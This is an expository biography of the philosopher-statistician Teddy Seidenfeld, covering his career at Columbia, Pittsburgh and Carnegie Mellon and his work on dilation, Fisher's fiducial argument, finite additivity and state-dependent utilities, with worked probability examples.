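# Teddy Seidenfeld: Career and Main Works in Philosophy and Statistics

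## Education, academic posts and honors

Teddy Seidenfeld (born in New York City in May 1948) is an American philosopher and statistician. He has taught at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh since 1985, and he works on the foundations of probability, statistics and decision theory. Most of that work examines how far the standard Bayesian account of belief and choice holds. In *Reflections on the Foundations of Probability and Statistics* (2022), a volume of essays in his honor, Augustin, Cozman and Wheeler remark on his taste for pushing a theory to the point where it has consequences nobody expected or wanted. Seidenfeld told them in an August 2020 interview that he has no bag of tricks. He and his co-authors look for unstated premises in familiar arguments, and he admitted that one of their basic results took them nearly twenty years to see.

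### The standard account, in one bet

A $4 ticket pays $10 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability, so a buyer who thinks rain and no rain are equally likely has a credence of 0.5 in rain. The expected utility of an option is the average of its values in the possible states, weighted by the probability of each state. For sums this small, dollars can stand in for utility, so buying the ticket has an expected utility of 0.5 × $6 − 0.5 × $4 = $1. Declining has an expected utility of zero, so the buyer should buy the ticket.

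A standard Bayesian agent makes every choice this way. It has one probability function over events and one utility function over outcomes, and it always takes an option with the highest expected utility. When it receives evidence, it updates its probabilities by conditioning. Suppose the buyer began with a credence of 0.5 in a cloudy morning and 0.4 in a cloudy morning followed by rain. On waking to clouds, the buyer divides 0.4 by 0.5 and gets a credence of 0.8 in rain, so the ticket is now worth $8.

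The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets to explain why degrees of belief should behave like probabilities. Suppose someone regards $6 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $10 if it stays dry. That person will buy both for $12 and collect exactly $10 whatever the weather. If the prices are $3 each, someone who has to sell at them takes in $6 and pays out $10. In de Finetti's sense, betting prices are coherent if nobody can combine them into a sure loss. Here, coherence requires the two prices to add up to $10, as the two probabilities must add up to 1. It doesn't determine which pair of prices to have, so $9 and $1 are as coherent as $5 and $5.

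A person who knows almost nothing about tomorrow's weather may see no reason to settle on 0.5 or any other number as the probability of rain. A set of probabilities can then represent the person's opinion, say every value from 0.3 to 0.6. Buying the ticket at $2 has an expected profit under every value in the set, and buying it at $7 has an expected loss under every value. At $4, the expected result ranges from a loss of $1 to a profit of $2, depending on the value used. Isaac Levi, the philosopher who supervised Seidenfeld's doctorate, called such a state indeterminate probability, meaning that no function in the set is the agent's single true credence. The whole field is usually called imprecise probability, a phrase that the Society for Imprecise Probabilities: Theories and Applications (SIPTA) uses for every mathematical model that measures chance or uncertainty without sharp numbers.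 Levi himself reserved "imprecise" for a single credence that someone has only partly measured. The standard Bayesian agent is the special case where the set has one member, and much of Seidenfeld's work concerns what changes when it has more.

### Rochester and Columbia

Seidenfeld started at the University of Rochester as a pre-medical student, soon switched to mathematics and philosophy, and graduated with the class of 1969. He credits the switch to two teachers. One, the mathematician Stanley Tennenbaum, taught number theory and set theory through the students' own questions. Anyone who answered had to label the answer a guess, a reasonable conjecture or knowledge. Seidenfeld told Augustin and colleagues that a student who chose "knowledge" might have to stake the course grade on defending the claim on the spot. Tennenbaum also found him problems on the combinatorics of finite Boolean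 algebras, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Those problems led him to logic and so to the philosophy department.

Its chair, Henry Kyburg, taught him mathematical logic and inductive logic in the same semester. From these two courses Seidenfeld concluded, too quickly by his own account, that philosophy was applied Boolean algebra, which was exactly what he wanted. Kyburg had his own theory of probability, which assigns a claim an interval of values instead of a single number. Seidenfeld bought the 1961 book that set it out, *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief*. He found the motivation compelling but could not follow the formal derivations.

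Seidenfeld learned an interval theory of probability as an undergraduate from its inventor, Kyburg, and had no serious exposure to Bayesian methods until graduate school. That order probably helps explain why it seemed entirely natural to him when Levi later began to replace single probabilities with sets. He had already heard Levi speak at Rochester, where the small department had an unusual run of visitors in those years. Seidenfeld suspects Kyburg helped bring them. In one term, Levi and Richard Jeffrey came in different weeks to present competing accounts of what it is to accept a hypothesis.

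For graduate school, Kyburg wrote Seidenfeld a letter of introduction to Sidney Morgenbesser at Columbia University, where Kyburg had taken his own doctorate. Seidenfeld and Morgenbesser talked for about 45 minutes, and the conversation persuaded Seidenfeld to study philosophy at Columbia and give up the idea of a career in mathematics. He began in earnest in fall 1970, the same term Levi joined the faculty. At a departmental party that fall, he told the logician Charles Parsons that he wanted to work on decision problems. In logic, a decision problem is the search for a mechanical procedure that settles every question of some kind, and Parsons replied carefully that those issues had mostly been solved. Parsons's mood improved once Seidenfeld mentioned Levi, who studied the decisions people make under uncertainty.

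Levi assigned Seidenfeld a thesis on the statistical ideas of R. A. Fisher. The committee had five members, all from Columbia: Levi as advisor, Morgenbesser as chair, Parsons, and two statisticians from outside the department, Burton Singer and Bruce Levin. Herbert Robbins, who chaired mathematical statistics, apparently had an unresolved feud with the philosopher Ernest Nagel over the foundations of empirical Bayes methods, dating from a 1961 conference, and philosophers were unwelcome in his department. Seidenfeld recalls that before meeting Singer he had to wait for a phone call saying Robbins had left the building. He defended the thesis in fall 1975.

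### Pittsburgh and St. Louis

That same fall he became an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of Pittsburgh, where he stayed for six years. The senior philosophers there included Carl Hempel, Wilfrid Sellars, Nuel Belnap and Adolf Grünbaum. He was even luckier to have the statisticians on the floors above, since he had just spent two years reading Fisher. C. R. Rao, one of Fisher's most distinguished students, was willing to discuss Fisher's ideas with him. J. K. Ghosh came for a year and taught Seidenfeld and some other junior faculty a course on statistical estimation and another on optimal stopping, the problem of when to quit collecting data and decide. Robbins co-wrote the textbook for the stopping course.

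Kyburg and Levi urged Seidenfeld to turn his thesis into a book. Kyburg copy-edited it, and it came out in 1979 in the Theory and Decision Library series. That year Seidenfeld also joined a graduate seminar with Joseph (Jay) Kadane and Mark Schervish at Carnegie Mellon, a fifteen-minute walk from his office. The two statisticians became his main collaborators.

In 1981 he moved to Washington University in St. Louis, where he spent four years as an associate professor. There he argued at length with his colleague Edward (Ned) McClennen about sequential decisions, and worked through a set theory textbook in an evening reading group that the logician Joe Ullian ran from his apartment.

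### A new department at Carnegie Mellon

Until 1985 Carnegie Mellon had only an undergraduate program in philosophy, housed in the History Department. Two founders of the full department emphasize different reasons for its creation. According to Seidenfeld, three very senior professors, Herbert Simon, the logician Dana Scott, and Kadane, lobbied the university's president, Richard Cyert, for a specialized research unit in logic, the philosophy of science and the philosophy of social science. Clark Glymour, a philosopher of science then at Pittsburgh, became the first head. In *An Academic Biography*, a memoir he wrote at Carnegie Mellon's request, Glymour says that Cyert wanted a chapter of the honor society Phi Beta Kappa, which allowed chapters only at universities with a philosophy department. The two accounts are compatible, since the professors had a plan for the department and Cyert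 had his own reason to fund one.

The university's statisticians had a lot to do with the philosophy department's wish for a specialist in the foundations of statistics. Under Morris DeGroot from 1966 and Kadane from 1972, the Statistics Department had become, in Seidenfeld's judgment, one of the very best in Bayesian methods. It was also close to the president, Cyert, who oversaw it directly until 1981, without a dean in between, and who wrote about a dozen publications with DeGroot. Two statisticians, Kadane and Stephen Fienberg, sat on the committee that chose the philosophy head. By Glymour's account, they had wanted to bring Seidenfeld to Carnegie Mellon since before the philosophy department existed, and they knew that Glymour, briefly Seidenfeld's colleague at Pittsburgh, admired him. They correctly expected that Seidenfeld would get an offer if Glymour became head.

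Glymour, for his part, wanted colleagues who thought that real philosophy is not divorced from the mathematical and empirical sciences. He also took the job largely to continue a project on algorithms that would search statistical data for causal explanations. Seidenfeld had spent a decade studying what data can and cannot justify, so his work was clearly related to that project.

The department opened in fall 1985. Seidenfeld lists four founding senior faculty: himself, Glymour, the proof theorist Wilfried Sieg, who came from Columbia, and Dan Hausman, a philosopher of economics. *30 Years of Philosophy at CMU* (Dandoy 2015) lists only the first three, perhaps because Hausman later left for the University of Wisconsin. Two of Glymour's former graduate students, Peter Spirtes and Kevin Kelly, joined at the start in junior posts. Dandoy quotes a later department head as saying that Cyert told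 the founders to make sure they were the best in the world at what they did, whatever the department became. Glymour bought second-hand desks, and he and one of his daughters painted the offices because the department could not afford the campus painters.

Seidenfeld holds a joint appointment in statistics. His new office was just down the hall from Kadane's and Schervish's, and he says their work together sped up once he was back in Pittsburgh.

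### Offices and honors

Glymour stayed on as head for five years and then handed the post to Seidenfeld, so Seidenfeld took over in about 1990. Seidenfeld has also directed the philosophy department's graduate program in logic and computation, co-directed the university's graduate program in machine learning, and chaired the Faculty Senate. Glymour, who also chaired the Senate, describes the job as a year of monthly meetings with the provost, one address to the trustees, and whatever reform the chair can push through in between.

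His offices outside the university have mostly been in the field of imprecise probability. He was a founding member of SIPTA and sat on its first executive committee, from February 2002 to October 2006. According to SIPTA's lists, he then served as secretary until July 2009, on a committee that also included Levi, and as president for two terms, from 14 July 2009 to 3 July 2013. He remained an advisory member until 2015, a role given automatically to former presidents who hold no other. The society's main event is a symposium held every two years since 1999. The fourth was held at Carnegie Mellon in July 2005, and *Dealing with Imprecise Probabilities*, a report on some of its talks, credits Seidenfeld, Fabio Cozman and Robert Nau as the main organizers.

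The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected Seidenfeld in 2001, with philosophy as his specialty. Its member entry, *Teddy I. Seidenfeld*, lists among his subjects the old suspicion, pressed by Fisher, that Gregor Mendel's counts of pea plants fit Mendel's theory too well to be true.

Seidenfeld is the Herbert A. Simon University Professor of Philosophy and Statistics at Carnegie Mellon, according to the university's *Teddy Seidenfeld*. The chair is named after Simon, one of the three professors who lobbied for the philosophy department. "University Professor" is the highest distinction Carnegie Mellon gives a faculty member, according to its *CMU Honors 6 Faculty as University Professors*. In 2026 the university still listed Seidenfeld among its core philosophy faculty. The University of Pittsburgh also lists him as adjunct faculty in history and philosophy of science.

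The 2022 volume was planned for Seidenfeld's seventieth birthday but took several years longer than its editors had expected. It appeared in the series that had published his first book. The first of its thirteen chapters is the interview, and the second is a new paper that Seidenfeld wrote with Ruobin Gong, Kadane, Schervish and Rafael Stern. The paper addresses a problem that Glymour raised for Bayesians in 1980. If scientists already know a fact E for certain, then E has probability 1, and conditioning on it doesn't change the probability of any hypothesis H: P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(H). Yet old facts do seem to support new theories, as the long-known drift in Mercury's orbit supported Einstein's theory of gravity. Gong and her co-authors start from the idea that an explanation can have value even when nobody doubts the fact it explains. A hypothesis that accounts for a surprising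 fact becomes worth testing on new data, even though the fact doesn't raise its probability.

Most of the other eleven chapters take up themes from Seidenfeld's work, including several on how to choose when one's probabilities form a set. Levi wrote no chapter, but a few days before he died he sent Augustin and colleagues a message saying that he might no longer have the stamina to contribute anything essential. He wrote that he had admired Seidenfeld, first as one of his best students and then as a colleague. He recommended the work to anyone who takes the quest for truth seriously, but added, "And I may not always agree with him."

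## Doctoral work under Isaac Levi: free evidence and Fisher's fiducial argument

Levi brought decision theory to almost everything he taught. In *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, Seidenfeld places him in the American pragmatist tradition of Peirce, James and Dewey, and emphasizes his view that every large philosophical problem involves decision theory. In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), for example, Levi treated accepting a hypothesis as a choice in which an inquirer weighs the risk of error against the gain in information.

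Kyburg started from inference instead. In his theory, the probability that an individual has a trait comes from what we know about the trait's frequency in a class the individual belongs to. We often know these frequencies only roughly, so the probabilities are intervals. An individual belongs to many classes, so the theory needs rules for choosing among them. Under one of these, the Strength Rule, if the interval from one class lies inside the interval from another, Kyburg counts the two as not in conflict and uses the narrower one.

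Seidenfeld told Augustin and colleagues that as a new graduate student he was happily ignorant of how this clashes with Levi's more Bayesian outlook. One of Levi's examples shows the clash precisely. Petersen is a Swede who lives in Malmö. Protestants make up 90% of all Swedes and either 85%, 91% or 95% of those in Malmö, but nobody knows which of the three. The interval for Malmö therefore runs from 0.85 to 0.95. The exact figure of 0.90 for all Swedes lies inside it, so by the Strength Rule the probability that Petersen is a Protestant is 0.90.

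If someone rules out 95%, the interval for Malmö shrinks to 0.85–0.91, which still contains 0.90, so Kyburg's answer stays at 0.90. If someone rules out 91% instead, the remaining values are 85% and 95%, and the answer is again 0.90. A person who updates by conditioning can match both answers only if the weights on 85%, 91% and 95% are in the ratio 1:5:1, because averaging 85% and 91% to 90% requires five times as much weight on 91%, and averaging 85% and 95% to 90% requires equal weights. Over all three hypotheses, those weights give (0.85 + 5 × 0.91 + 0.95) / 7, or about 0.907, but Kyburg's answer there was 0.90. No single probability function can produce all three of his answers, and neither can a set of functions, because every function in the set would have to produce them. Levi concluded that the rule was wrong, while Kyburg kept it and gave up the demand that probabilities before and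 after learning fit together by conditioning.

### Good's theorem

Levi's first assignment for Seidenfeld was about "On the Principle of Total Evidence", a short 1967 note by the British statistician I. J. Good. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both are correct relative to their evidence. Good answered that people who look at free evidence before deciding can expect to do at least as well as people who don't.

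The proof takes three lines. Let a* be the option with the highest expected utility now, and let e be any possible result of the observation.

1. After result e, the agent will pick the best option given e, and its expected utility is at least that of a* given e.
2. Weight both sides by the probability of e and add up over all the results.
3. On one side is the value of looking first. On the other is the expected utility of a* now, because an expectation is the weighted average of its conditional expectations.

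Looking first is strictly better whenever some result with positive probability would make another option better than a*.

The rain ticket from earlier wins $6 or loses $4 at even odds, so it is worth $1. Suppose the buyer can first see a free forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether or not it will rain. Half the time, the forecast is for rain. The buyer's credence in rain then rises to 0.8, and the ticket is worth 0.8 × $6 − 0.2 × $4 = $4. When the forecast is for dry weather, the ticket is worth 0.2 × $6 − 0.8 × $4 = −$2, so the buyer declines it. Looking first is therefore worth half of $4, or $2, twice as much as buying the ticket right away.

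According to Wheeler, Bayesian lore turned this into a principle of rationality that one should never turn down free information. The argument goes back at least to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, decades before Good. On the traditional view, apparent exceptions involve some hidden drawback of learning, such as time or distraction. But the theorem assumes that the agent has one probability function, conditions it on the evidence, and maximizes expected utility with it both before and after learning.

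### What Seidenfeld found with sets

Levi asked Seidenfeld to extend Good's theorem to interval-valued probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, the standard way to update a set of probability functions is to condition each function that gives the evidence a positive probability. The choice rule is less settled. A cautious agent might judge each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. Seidenfeld found simple statistical examples where Good's result fails for an agent who updates and chooses this way.

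A toss of a fair coin, where heads has probability 1/2, is enough to show this. Let E be an event independent of the toss, about which the agent knows nothing, so that its probability p could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who has seen both outcomes offers to tell the agent, for free, whether heads and E agree, meaning that both are true or both are false.

Whatever p is, the chance that heads and E agree is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. Both are true with probability ½p, so the probability of heads, given that they agree, is ½p / ½ = p. Given that they disagree, it is 1 − p. Because the agent has no idea what p is, learning whether they agree changes the probability of heads from exactly ½ to a range from 0 to 1, whichever answer the agent gets.

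This agent is offered a bet that wins $6 on heads and loses $4 on tails. Before the agent hears the answer, the bet's expected value is $1 under every probability function in the set, so the agent accepts. After either answer, the lowest expected value is a loss of $4, so the agent refuses and gets nothing. An agent who foresees this would pay up to $1 not to hear the answer.

Kyburg's theory avoids the problem. The agent knows that fair coins land heads half the time, but knows nothing about how often they do among tosses that "agree" with E. The interval for that narrower class is 0 to 1, which contains the exact value 1/2, so the Strength Rule keeps 1/2 and the agent still takes the bet. Seidenfeld showed that a version of Good's theorem holds in Kyburg's system because of this rule. The same rule departs from conditioning in Petersen's case, so Kyburg protects the value of free evidence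 by giving up a principle that most Bayesians would be very reluctant to lose.

Seidenfeld says the result apparently delighted Levi, who told Good about it. Good answered with a second note in 1974, "A Little Learning Can Be Dangerous!", where the effect first appeared in print.

### Dilation

About twenty years later, Seidenfeld returned to the subject at Carnegie Mellon with the statistician Larry Wasserman and Tim Herron, a graduate student in philosophy. "Dilation for Sets of Probabilities", which he and Wasserman published in 1993, was the first systematic study of dilation, in which every possible result of an observation widens the range of probabilities given to an event. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) presented dilation to robust Bayesians, who replace a single prior with a neighborhood of priors to see how much their conclusions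 depend on the choice. Dilation matters to them in practice because more data can widen every one of their bounds.

In the coin case the range widens in both directions, which Wasserman and Seidenfeld call strict dilation. This requires "agree" to be evidence against heads under some functions in the set and evidence for heads under others. If hearing "agree" lowers the bottom of the range for heads, some function gives heads a lower probability after "agree" than any function gave it before, so under that function "agree" is evidence against heads. By the same reasoning at the top of the range, "agree" is evidence for heads under some other function, so the agent can't tell which way the evidence points. If the agent knew only that p was above 1/2, "agree" would be evidence for heads under every function. The range would still widen, but only upward from 1/2 after "agree" and only downward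 after "disagree", so the dilation would not be strict.

Critics see the coin case as a reason to reject sets of probabilities. The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010, using a very similar coin, that a sensible person's credence in heads should stay at 1/2. The agent knows in advance that either answer will lead to the range from 0 to 1, so it is hard to see why 1/2 should be the right opinion before the answer comes. Paying to avoid free evidence also looks irrational.

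James Joyce, a philosopher who defends sets of probabilities, replied that the agent doesn't end up with the same opinion either way. After "agree", each function's probability for heads equals its probability for E; after "disagree", the two add up to 1. The opinions are therefore opposites, even though the ranges are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the general point that the range of values for a claim does not adequately represent someone's belief in it. Joyce's reply deals with the foreseen opinion, but the agent would still pay up to $1 not to be told.

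That payment depends on the choice rule as well as on the set of probabilities. Under Levi's rule, E-admissibility, the agent may either take or refuse the bet after hearing the answer, so the loss is possible but not forced. Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern suggested in 2004 that agents should check in advance whether updating on a piece of evidence would help, and ignore the evidence if it wouldn't. The coin case therefore counts against combining sets of probabilities, conditioning and choice by lowest expectation, but it doesn't settle which of the three to give up.

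Dilation can also be harmless. In "Learning and Total Evidence with Imprecise Probabilities" (2022), Seidenfeld, Gong, Kadane, Schervish and Stern discuss the Monty Hall problem, in which a car is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it, say door 2. The total evidence is that the host opened door 2, not just that the car isn't there. If the car is behind door 1, the host could have opened either door 2 or door 3, and the contestant may have no idea of the probability q that the host would choose door 2. The probability that the car is behind door 1 is then q / (1 + q), which ranges from 0 to 1/2. It was 1/3 before the host opened a door, and the range is the same if the host opens door 3, so this is dilation. But switching wins with a probability of at least 1/2 whatever q is, so the contestant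 can switch without knowing q.

Bayesians often find it reassuring that people who start with different priors tend to agree in the long run, once they share enough evidence. Seidenfeld and his co-authors contrast this with dilation, which they present as a warning about the short run. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, question how direct the contrast is. The long-run theorems concern the largest disagreement over all events, while dilation concerns one event. In the coin case, the functions already disagreed completely about E before the answer. Afterwards they also disagree completely about heads, but their largest disagreement has not grown.

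In 2023 Seidenfeld and Michele Caprio studied the opposite effect, a narrowing of the range that they call constriction. Conditioning can't guarantee constriction, although it can widen the range whatever the result of the observation. The function that gives an event its highest probability before the observation gives it a probability that is an average of that function's probabilities after each possible result. At least one of these must be as high or higher, so the top of the range can't fall after every result. Caprio and Seidenfeld show that other procedures can constrict, with or without new evidence. For instance, a group's range of opinion shrinks if its members average their probabilities.

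### The fiducial argument

Levi noticed that Seidenfeld was more comfortable with statistical inference than with decision theory, and chose the thesis topic accordingly. Seidenfeld read all five volumes of Fisher's collected papers for it. His main subject was the fiducial argument, Fisher's attempt to get a probability distribution for an unknown parameter from data without a prior distribution. Zabell (1992), in *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument*, traces the argument to 1930, when Fisher was looking for an alternative to inverse methods, which apply Bayes' theorem to a prior.

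Suppose an instrument measures an unknown quantity θ, and its reading X has a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1. The error, X − θ, then has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, whatever θ is. So there is about a 95% probability that X − θ lies between −2 and 2. If the instrument reads 10, substituting 10 for X gives about a 95% probability that 10 − θ lies between −2 and 2, and therefore that θ lies between 8 and 12, without using a prior for θ.

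The problem with the substitution is that 95% is the probability of a small error before the reading, while the relevant probability afterwards is that of a small error given that X = 10. The two are equal only if the reading is irrelevant to the error. Often the reading is clearly relevant. For example, someone whose prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 would conclude from a reading of 10 that the error was probably about 5, and would give θ about a 1 in 90,000 chance of lying between 8 and 12.

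No ordinary prior for θ makes every reading of X irrelevant to the error. The error is independent of θ by assumption, and X is θ plus the error, so the covariance of X with the error equals the variance of the error, which is 1. If X were irrelevant to the error, that covariance would be 0. This argument assumes that θ has a finite variance, but the conclusion holds without it. A flat prior over the whole number line does give Fisher's answer, but its total is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution in the usual sense.

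Representing ignorance by a set of priors doesn't make the argument work either. If the set contains every prior, each one gives a small error a 95% probability before the reading, but after any reading the probabilities range from 0 to 1. This is dilation again, so Levi's two assignments are closely related.

### Hacking, Kyburg and the hollow cube

The thesis's second goal was to compare two philosophers' attempts to supply the missing step. Ian Hacking, in *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965), proposed a principle of irrelevance: data are irrelevant to a group of hypotheses if they leave the relative likelihoods of the hypotheses unchanged. Before the reading, the probability density of an error of 0 is about 1.65 times that of an error of 1. After a reading of 10, those errors correspond to θ = 10 and θ = 9, and the ratio of their likelihoods is still about 1.65. The ratio is also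 unchanged for any other pair of errors, so by Hacking's principle the reading is irrelevant to hypotheses about the error.

In a 1974 book, Kyburg treated the fiducial argument as direct inference, which goes from a known frequency to the probability of a single case. Errors are smaller than 2 in about 95% of all measurements. Nobody knows the frequency for the narrower class of measurements that read 10, so its interval is 0 to 1, and under the Strength Rule the probability stays at 95%.

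Seidenfeld objected to both. In "Direct Inference and Inverse Inference" (1978), he argued against deriving inverse inference (from data to an unknown parameter) from direct inference in this way. *Philosophical Problems of Statistical Inference* (1979), the book based on his thesis, discusses the reconstructions at length. His 1992 paper, "R. A. Fisher's Fiducial Argument and Bayes' Theorem", which appeared in the same issue of *Statistical Science* as Zabell's history, uses a hollow cube as its counterexample.

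Let θ be the length of a cube's edge. One instrument measures the edge, and another measures the volume, θ³, perhaps by filling the cube with liquid. Both have normally distributed errors of a known size. Someone could use the fiducial distribution from the edge reading as a prior and update it on the volume reading with Bayes' theorem, or start with the fiducial distribution from the volume reading and update it on the edge reading. Both methods use the same data, so they should give the same answer.

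The two routes give different results. Turning a distribution over volumes into one over edges multiplies the density by 3θ², and that factor remains in the final distribution. Because it is 2.25 times as large at an edge of 12 as at an edge of 8, the second route gives odds for 12 against 8 that are 2.25 times as high as the first route's. Fisher could hardly object to the method, because he had used a fiducial distribution from one kind of observation as the prior for another.

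The cube is a serious problem for Hacking because both errors pass his test of irrelevance, and nothing in the test favors one starting point over the other. Kyburg can avoid the problem by refusing to update with Bayes' theorem at the second step, but this is the same concession he already made in the Petersen case.

Dawid (2020), in *Fiducial inference then and now*, quotes Zabell's verdict that the argument was "Fisher's one great failure", but also describes a recent revival. Many of the newer methods use fiducial distributions to construct intervals, then judge the intervals by how often they contain the true value in repeated use. On that view the two routes through the cube are two procedures, which can differ without contradiction. This is a good reply for someone who wants reliable intervals, but it doesn't restore the probability Fisher came to want, that of θ given the reading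 actually made. In a way it returns to his 1930 version, which Zabell finds almost indistinguishable from Jerzy Neyman's confidence intervals, where the 95% describes the procedure. Dawid finds that fiducial inference is unambiguous and self-consistent only under very limited conditions, which largely supports Seidenfeld's objection.

Seidenfeld later disputed another of Fisher's arguments, the 1936 charge that someone had doctored Mendel's pea counts. In "P's in a Pod" (1998), he argued that Fisher had ignored sequential features of the experiments and pooled their results by debatable methods. He also suggested a small change to Mendel's theory that would make its close fit to the counts less surprising.

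## The collaboration with Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish

Kadane came to Carnegie Mellon in 1971, after posts at Yale and the Center for Naval Analyses. His research extends from the theory of uncertainty to archaeology, air pollution and internet auctions, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Joseph Kadane*. Schervish joined the statistics faculty in 1979, the year Kadane offered a graduate seminar on de Finetti's *Theory of Probability*. Seidenfeld told Augustin and colleagues that the class covered about a chapter a week at first. By the fourth week, when it turned to conditional probability, only Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld were left. They never reached chapter 5, because they spent the rest of the term on one problem, which led to their first joint report. In 2020 Seidenfeld said that they still met almost weekly. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists a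 2024 paper in which they and Rafael Stern return to finite additivity, the subject of that first report.

### Finite additivity and the coin

A probability is finitely additive if the probability that one of finitely many exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity extends this rule to infinite sequences of exclusive events. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1984) point out in *The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities* that Andrei Kolmogorov, who wrote the standard axioms, justified only finite additivity and assumed countable additivity "for expedience". Nearly everyone has followed him, but de Finetti did not, because his betting argument supports only finite additivity.

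The difference matters for picking a positive integer at random, with each equally likely. If every integer had the same positive probability, the probabilities of enough of them would add up to more than 1, so each must have probability 0. Countable additivity would then make the total 0, so no countably additive distribution can treat all the integers equally. A finitely additive distribution can give each integer probability 0 and the whole set probability 1.

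Now suppose someone tosses a fair coin and then picks a positive integer n. After tails, each n has probability 1/2ⁿ, so 1 has probability 1/2, 2 has probability 1/4, and so on. After heads, n comes from the "uniform" distribution that gives every integer probability 0. Tails and n together have probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, while heads and n together have probability 0. Someone who gives heads a probability of 1/2 before learning n must therefore give it a probability of 0 afterwards, whichever n it is.

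In this situation, called non-conglomerability, the probability of an event lies outside the range of its conditional probabilities across a partition, a set of exclusive possibilities that covers every case. Good's theorem may then fail, because its proof treats an expectation as the weighted average of its conditional expectations.

It also seems to expose the person to a sure loss. The person will pay $5 for a ticket that pays $10 on heads. For every n, the person will also sell a $10 ticket on heads for $1, with the sale called off unless that n comes up. Exactly one of these sales goes ahead. After heads, the person gains $5 on the first ticket and loses $9 on the second. After tails, the person loses $5 and gains $1, so the loss is $4 either way. The person still counts as coherent in de Finetti's sense, but only because his definition considers finitely many bets at a time.

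### How large the gap can be

De Finetti had noticed non-conglomerability about fifty years before the 1984 paper. Schervish and colleagues worked out when it happens and how bad it can get. They started from a known result that every finitely additive probability P is a weighted average

P = αP₁ + βP₂, with α + β = 1,

where P₁ is countably additive and P₂ is purely finitely additive, meaning that it has no countably additive part. The weights are unique. They proved two things about β:

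1. If P(E) is more than b above P(E | h) for every h in a countable partition, or more than b below it for every h, then b is at most β.
2. If β is positive, then for every ε > 0 there are an event E and a countable partition such that P(E) − P(E | h) > β − ε for every h.

The second result assumes that P is defined for all countable combinations of its events and takes infinitely many values. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish also proved it for probabilities with finitely many values, if P is defined for every subset of the space and its conditional probabilities fit together consistently. So a probability of either kind that is not countably additive fails to be conglomerable in some countable partition. In the coin case, β is the weight on heads, 1/2, and the gap is also 1/2, which is the largest that β allows.

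To prove the first result, suppose P(E | h) is less than P(E) − b for every h. Multiplying by P(h) and summing over h shows that the parts of E in the different cells have a total probability of at most P(E) − b. Adding the probability that E is false gives a total of at most 1 − b. But those parts and the event that E is false form a countable partition, and the probabilities in any countable partition add up to at least 1 − β, because the countably additive part of P contributes its full weight of 1 − β. So 1 − β is at most 1 − b, and b is at most β.

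For any finite list of partitions someone cares about, there is a purely finitely additive probability that is conglomerable in all of them. But mixing probabilities that are each conglomerable in a partition can produce one that isn't, as the coin example shows. Someone certain of heads, or certain of tails, has no problem when n is revealed, but someone who gives each a probability of 1/2 does.

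### Why not just require countable additivity?

If a person's opinion is certain to move in a known direction, their current opinion seems mistaken. Countable additivity prevents such a predictable change in every countable partition, and it rules out the uniform distribution on the integers. Many people would therefore take the coin case as a good reason to require countable additivity.

The trio replied in *Nonconglomerability for Countably Additive Measures That Are Not κ-Additive* (2017). A random point between 0 and 1 is a lot like a random integer, in that each point has probability 0 but the whole interval has probability 1. This doesn't violate countable additivity, because the points are uncountable, but additivity fails over the full collection. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved that if additivity fails at some uncountable size κ, then conglomerability fails in some partition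 with at most κ members. The proof requires some technical assumptions about κ and about which events have probabilities. Someone who insists on conglomerability in every partition would have to give up the uniform distribution on an interval and the normal distribution, which hardly any statistician would do.

Defenders of countable additivity can avoid the 2017 theorem's conclusion by adopting Kolmogorov's definition of conditional probability. The theorem uses a theory due to de Finetti and Lester Dubins, in which the probability of E given h depends only on E and h, even if h has probability 0. In *Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations* (1975), Dubins showed that such conditional probabilities can cover all pairs of events where the second is not empty. Kolmogorov instead defined conditional probability relative to a whole partition, and with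 his definition countably additive probabilities are generally conglomerable. However, the same information can then lead to different probabilities. Suppose someone learns that a random point on a globe lies on a particular great circle. If the circle is treated as the equator, one of the parallels of latitude, every part of it is equally likely. If it is treated as a circle of longitude, the parts near the equator are likelier than the parts near the poles. Rotating the grid turns one description of the circle into the other.

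The 2017 theorem therefore shows that, on de Finetti's and Dubins's account of conditioning, conglomerability can't justify stopping at countable additivity, but it doesn't show that countable additivity is wrong. The 2024 paper returns to this concern and also considers cases where finitely additive probabilities exist but countably additive ones don't.

### State-dependent utilities

De Finetti and Leonard Savage both identified a person's probabilities from preferences among bets. In "State-dependent Utilities" (1990), Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish showed that this method needs an assumption about which prizes are worth the same in every state, and that the method cannot supply that assumption itself.

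A later paper by Schervish, Kadane and Seidenfeld provides a good example using exchange rates. Suppose the currencies are dollars and euros, and a euro will be worth $0.50 in state 1 and $2 in state 2. An agent is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 in state 1 and a ticket that pays $1 in state 2. If a dollar has the same value in both states, the agent must assign each state a probability of 1/2.

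A ticket that pays €1 in state 1 is worth $0.50 there, and a ticket that pays €1 in state 2 is worth $2 there. The same agent therefore values the second ticket four times as much as the first. If a euro has the same value in both states, state 2 must be four times as probable as state 1, so the probabilities are 1/5 and 4/5. The agent's preferences are the same under both descriptions, and both predict the same choice among any such tickets. Seidenfeld told Augustin and colleagues that the familiar theories give no guidance about which currency to hold constant, and that theories with sets of probabilities have the same problem.

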